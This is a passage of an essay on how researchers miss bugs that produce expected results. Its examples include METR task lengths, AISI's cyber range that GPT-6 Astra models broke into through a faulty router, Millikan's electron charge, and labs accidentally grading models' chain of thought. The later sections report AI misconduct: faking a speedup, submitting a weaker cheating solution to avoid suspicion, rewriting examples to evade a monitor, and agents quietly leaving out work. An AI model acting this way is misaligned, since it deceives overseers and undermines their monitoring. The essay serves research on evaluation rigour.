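The task lengths are also uncertain. In January 2026, METR reported that its collection included 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but that it had measured how long people took on only five of them and had estimated the rest. METR's later analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high, because a task can appear to be among the longest either because it is long or because its length was overestimated.

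Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide. Even after METR added more long tasks, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. The mistake still needed correcting, because the intervals are meant to show uncertainty about which tasks METR happened to use, while the penalty pushed every strong model's estimate in the same direction. But correcting it made the estimates only slightly more certain. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The analysis that estimated the 4.3-month doubling time also found that four reasonable models of progress fit METR's data equally well but make very different predictions.

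### The misconfigured router

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organization, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated company network). Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had strong security and no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

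Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. Its goal was to take over the Windows computers in the company's research department by obtaining a hash, a scrambled form of a password, for the main administrator account. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took the five hours in the headline, but the model's median time was 15.4 hours. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

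AISI's technical report also disclosed a setup error. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that the range's router was misconfigured. A model could fake connections so that they seemed to come from inside the network, then directly reach protected services, including the computers that control logins. AISI had intended the models to break into one of the company's outward-facing machines first.

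An attack on the intended network would have two parts, getting in and then taking over:

P(success) = P(getting in) × P(taking over after getting in)

The experiment provides a good deal of evidence about the second part. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's long-run success rate from its accidental starting position is probably above 74%. But we can't tell from these runs how often it would have got in without the router fault. If it always succeeded after breaking into an outward-facing machine, its success rate for the whole attack would equal its break-in rate, which could be 50% or 10%.

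The times and costs are uncertain for the same reason. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, and breaking into an outward-facing machine first would probably have added to that. That step could be trivial for these models or the hardest part.

The result still has some value despite the error. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding a path through a network with no "intentionally planted route". Nobody planted the router fault, and real networks have misconfigured routers too, so finding and using one is arguably part of the skill AISI wanted to test. The models also had to get past the remaining defences, and AISI reports that they did original security research and built their own tools to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest this was difficult, assuming it faced the same faulty router.

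The result is good evidence that the newer models can take over a well-defended network from a favourable position, but it doesn't show that they could have broken into the network AISI meant to build. This difference matters because AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for cyber capability.

The test had other limits that were known choices rather than errors, and repairing the router would not change them. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no people or AI systems were responding to the attacks. It also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login details, because they didn't work well in the simulation.

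AISI disclosed the fault along with the result. The records of the attacks could have exposed it, since they would show connections from the models' starting computer arriving with addresses from inside the network. Repairing the router and running GPT-6.2 Astra another 12 times would cost about $2,000 at the median price, or somewhat more if breaking in takes longer.

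## What does the rule miss when a wrong result looks right?

Distrusting surprising results only helps catch bugs that produce surprising results. When a bug gives the expected score, the rule gives researchers no reason to look for it. If enough of these bugs go unnoticed, published results come to agree with what researchers already believed, whether or not those beliefs are true.

### Stopping at the expected number

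Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments, and 30 of them have bugs that change the result. Ten of the 30 give surprising results, and the other 20 give roughly what the researchers expected. The lab checks every surprising result and finds eight of the ten bugs. Checking those results more carefully could find only two of the remaining 22 bugs, because the other 20 are in experiments whose results looked right.

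Researchers may also stop looking for bugs too early. Suppose a new method has no effect on accuracy, but the researcher expects a gain of three points. One bug lowers the new method's score by five points and another raises it by three, so the first run shows a loss of two. The researcher looks for a bug, finds the first one and fixes it. The next run shows the expected three-point gain, so the researcher stops looking, even though the second bug produced the entire gain.

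When many labs rework only the results that surprise them, their results can drift towards a shared belief. Suppose the true gain is zero but everyone expects 3 points. Bugs and noise scatter each attempt around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. A lab accepts a result within 2 points of what it expected, and otherwise changes something and tries again. The average accepted gain is then 2.2 points. If the next group of labs expects 2.2 points, it will report 1.6 on average, and the group after that will report 1.1. The published figure approaches zero only slowly, because each group reworks the results that differ most from the previous figure.

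### The charge of the electron

The physicist Richard Feynman thought something similar had happened in his field. Around 1913, Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops move through air. His value was slightly too low because he used too low a figure for the viscosity of air, which determines how strongly air slows a drop. The calculated charge is proportional to the viscosity raised to the power 1.5, so a viscosity 0.4% too low makes the charge about 0.6% too low.

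SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) quotes Feynman as writing that measurements of the electron's charge after Millikan's were each a little higher than the last. He says physicists who got a value far above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, but "didn't look so hard" when the value was close to Millikan's. Feynman gives no source for this.

SciPython collected the published values, and some of them appear below.

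| Year | Measurement | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan, oil drops | 1.592 |
| 1928 | Wadlund, X-rays | 1.592 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin, X-rays | 1.599 |
| 1931 | Bearden, X-rays | 1.603 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg, oil drops | 1.585 |
| 1936 | Kellström, new value for air viscosity | 1.607 |
| Today | Fixed by definition | 1.602 |

The values reached roughly the modern figure within a few years of physicists adopting the X-ray method, rather than climbing in small steps. The 1936 values were further off, some too high and some too low.

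DavePhD, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, rejects Feynman's account and quotes a 1935 physics review. According to the review, physicists in 1929 generally accepted Millikan's value as accurate to one part in 1,000. By 1935 they were openly discussing a rival value from X-rays that differed from Millikan's by more than seven parts in 1,000.

We can't tell from published values how hard anyone looked for mistakes, so Feynman may still be right about some physicists. Wadlund is the best candidate, because his X-ray result matched Millikan's almost exactly but was below the modern value by about four times its stated uncertainty. However, SciPython finds only two experiments that seem tied to Millikan's figure, and the modern value is within the uncertainty of one of them.

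Oil-drop experiments could also agree with each other simply because they used the same wrong viscosity for air, which would give even honest experimenters the same wrong charge. Only a method that didn't depend on air exposed the error.

A separate dispute concerns Millikan's own data. APS's *August, 1913* notes that his notebooks contain many more drops than he reported, although his paper said he had not selected them. APS reports elsewhere that David Goodstein of Caltech, who studied the notebooks, argues that Millikan left out drops because the observations were incomplete, not because the charges were inconvenient. Even if Goodstein is wrong, that wouldn't show that later physicists adjusted their results to match Millikan's.

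### Welcome results

Researchers may also check a surprising result less carefully when they like it. Kohavi and colleagues observe that people tend to question bad news about their own idea and celebrate good news.

Suppose a company tests useless features, and 20 bugs inflate the results while another 20 lower them. If the team finds 80% of the bugs that lower the results but only 20% of those that inflate them, four of the lowering bugs and 16 of the inflating ones remain. The company will think its features are better than they are, even though the bugs were evenly split at first.

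In AI safety, a demonstration of danger can be the expected result. Chandna and colleagues at first believed the evidence that human feedback trains models to mislead people, though they later disputed it. They write in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original paper seemed to demonstrate intuitions "that had been floating around for a while", and that its experiments with real people impressed them. They became suspicious only when they reran the code and the trained model kept choosing the same letter, which they might never have noticed if they had only cited the paper.

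### Grading the reasoning by accident

Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs that the model plans to cheat or deceive. This reasoning is less trustworthy if training rewarded the model for making it look good, so companies try to keep the reasoning away from the code that calculates rewards during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, disclosed that this separation had failed for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Four months before the update, Anthropic (2025) had added a paragraph to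 its system card for Opus 4.5 saying that it still avoided training on the model's reasoning.

Suppose a model can't fix a program, so it writes in its reasoning that it will change the test instead, and then does so. A grader that sees only the finished work may accept it. A grader that also reads the reasoning will probably give it a low score. The model can then get a higher score by fixing the program, or by changing the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

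Exposure doesn't always have this effect. If the reward code checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the reasoning doesn't affect the reward. But Anthropic says that in some cases preference models, which judge how good a response is, also saw the reasoning, so some of the training probably rewarded certain kinds of reasoning over others.

### Why the scores gave no warning

Suppose a model cheats on ten out of 100 tasks both before and after such training, but admits it in its reasoning eight times before and only twice after. A monitor that counts admissions will report that cheating has fallen from 8% to 2%. A company would hope for that result from better training, so nobody would look for a bug.

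The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research makes a similar point in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning). It argues that training pushes models to look good in general, which can hide the signs of a fault without removing the harm.

Another bug at Anthropic did produce a surprising number. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the company's August 2026 report on a dataset meant to teach models to admit bad behaviour. Each example contained bad behaviour followed by a confession. The model was supposed to learn only the confession, but the bug made it learn both. It then continued harmful behaviour that someone else had started for it about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a similar stage. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before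 the faulty data.

Nobody is sure how much harm the exposed reasoning did. In April, Anthropic considered it plausible that the error had made Mythos Preview better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing it down. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, success in attempts with long written reasoning had risen from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged its ability to monitor the model's reasoning.

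Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't clearly separate reasoning from answers, so ordinary training on the answers also affects the reasoning. Redwood also acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on written reasoning. Anthropic still concluded from its errors that its standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

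### Would 100 samples have been enough?

Redwood estimates that someone could probably have found the 8% error by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If a share p of episodes is affected, the chance that n random samples include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 8% and 100 samples, that is 99.98%. The reader also has to know that reasoning shouldn't be there, as Redwood points out.

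The August report gave new estimates, including a lower one for Mythos Preview. The table shows how well an audit of 100 samples would have worked for each model.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance of seeing one in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April estimate) | 8% | 99.98% |
| Mythos Preview (August estimate) | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
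| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

Redwood's estimate is therefore sound for Mythos Preview but not for every model. Redwood also thinks noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken only a few hours. If the 0.2% figure for Opus 4.6 is right, an auditor would have needed to read about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the error, which would take 25 hours at a minute each. A separate, earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 samples would have had less than a 1% chance of including an affected one.

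For rare faults, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a stored episode and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code must be reading the reasoning. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks in advance would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

Anthropic admits in the August report that it found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) notes that the 2.7% figure is a lower bound and that new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%.

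OpenAI made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that graders could read the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI discovered this because it had built an automated system. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which includes evidence that the models' reasoning remained useful for monitoring.

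### AI agents that do research

AI agents now do some research, and their results sometimes look better than they are. *Reward Hacking* describes a test in which Mythos Preview had to speed up a training program. The model found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the computation there, so the program only seemed faster.

If a program takes 100 seconds and 99 seconds of the work moves outside the timed section, it will seem 100 times as fast, which should make anyone suspicious. If only a third of the work moves, it will seem 1.5 times as fast, which could easily be mistaken for a real improvement.

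Another case comes from a transcript reported by Anthropic. Mythos Preview had several unfairly good solutions to an AI research task and submitted one with a worse score, apparently so that it would look less suspicious. A lab that checks only surprisingly high scores could miss this kind of cheating.

Automatic monitors can also miss wrong work that looks plausible. Anthropic tested one of its training monitors on known examples of reward hacking. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to have raised a serious alarm. In one example that it didn't detect reliably, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In others, the model did only the part of the task that the grader would check.

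Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught. After one rewrite, the monitor still caught every example often enough to raise the alarm. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the examples were no longer caught often enough to do so. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

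Research agents can also leave out part of the work without saying so. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. The agents improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and staff found out only three days later, when someone read the agents' notebook. There may be good reasons to refuse such a task, but a researcher who saw only the results might conclude there were no new methods to find.

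These cases show that agents can produce plausible but wrong results, but they don't show how often this happens. Reading the full record of the work helps catch such errors, as it did for the AI auditor that Queen and colleagues tested.

### The cost of checking ordinary results

The obvious remedy is to check expected results as carefully as surprising ones, but this takes much more time. Suppose a lab runs 200 experiments a year, 20 of them with surprising results, and a thorough check takes four hours. Checking the surprising results would take 80 hours, and checking the other 180 would take another 720, or 18 working weeks.

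A random audit takes less time. Checking 18 of the 180 unsurprising results takes 72 hours. If 10% of the 180 have bugs and a check finds 60% of bugs, the lab will find about one and leave around 17 undetected. But the lab can also use the audit to estimate how common such bugs are. If it finds six bugs instead of one, it has a serious problem with results that nobody suspected. And if a bug is in a script that many experiments share, finding it lets the lab correct more than one result.

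In preregistration, researchers write down how they will analyze an experiment before they see the results. For a language model experiment, the plan could include the prompts, the scoring program, the number of seeds and the checks that the code must pass. The researcher in the earlier example would then have to complete every check, even after the gain reached three points. But a plan can contain mistakes or turn out not to suit the data. If the model writes its answers in an unexpected format, the planned scoring program would produce a wrong result.

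Blind analysis hides the result while researchers are still making decisions. A computer alters the data so that they don't know their results until the analysis is mostly complete (Stanford News, 2015). Some fields of physics commonly use such methods, and in a 2015 essay in *Nature*, social psychologist Robert MacCoun and Nobel Prize-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended them for biology, psychology and the social sciences (PsyPost, *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*).

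In machine learning, a colleague's script could add a secret number between −10 and 10 to the measured gain. If the researcher sees a gain of 9.4 points, the true gain could be anywhere from −0.6 to 19.4. After the researcher finishes the checks and finalizes the code, the colleague reveals that the script added 6.1, so the true gain was 3.3 points. The researcher couldn't stop checking when the gain reached the value they expected, because they didn't know the true gain until the end.

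Blinding lets researchers adapt their analysis to the data, which a strict plan doesn't. But Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* says that blinding needs at least two parties, one to hide the results and another to analyse the data. Blinding can also hide useful warnings. A false gain of nine points might look like a gain of three, so nobody would suspect a bug until the team unblinded the result. The team would then have to reopen the analysis, and should say so in its report.

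Blind analysis is also harder to use in exploratory work, because researchers who don't yet know which number matters can't decide what to hide. mathbabe's *Debiasing techniques in science* (2015) calls the method interesting but doubts that it would be easy to apply in ordinary data science, where people look at the data first and then form a story from it.

Blinding also can't correct an error that everyone shares. Physicists who analysed oil drops blind but used Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air would still have found a charge about 0.6% too low. Blinding could only have stopped physicists with a better method from adjusting their results to match his.
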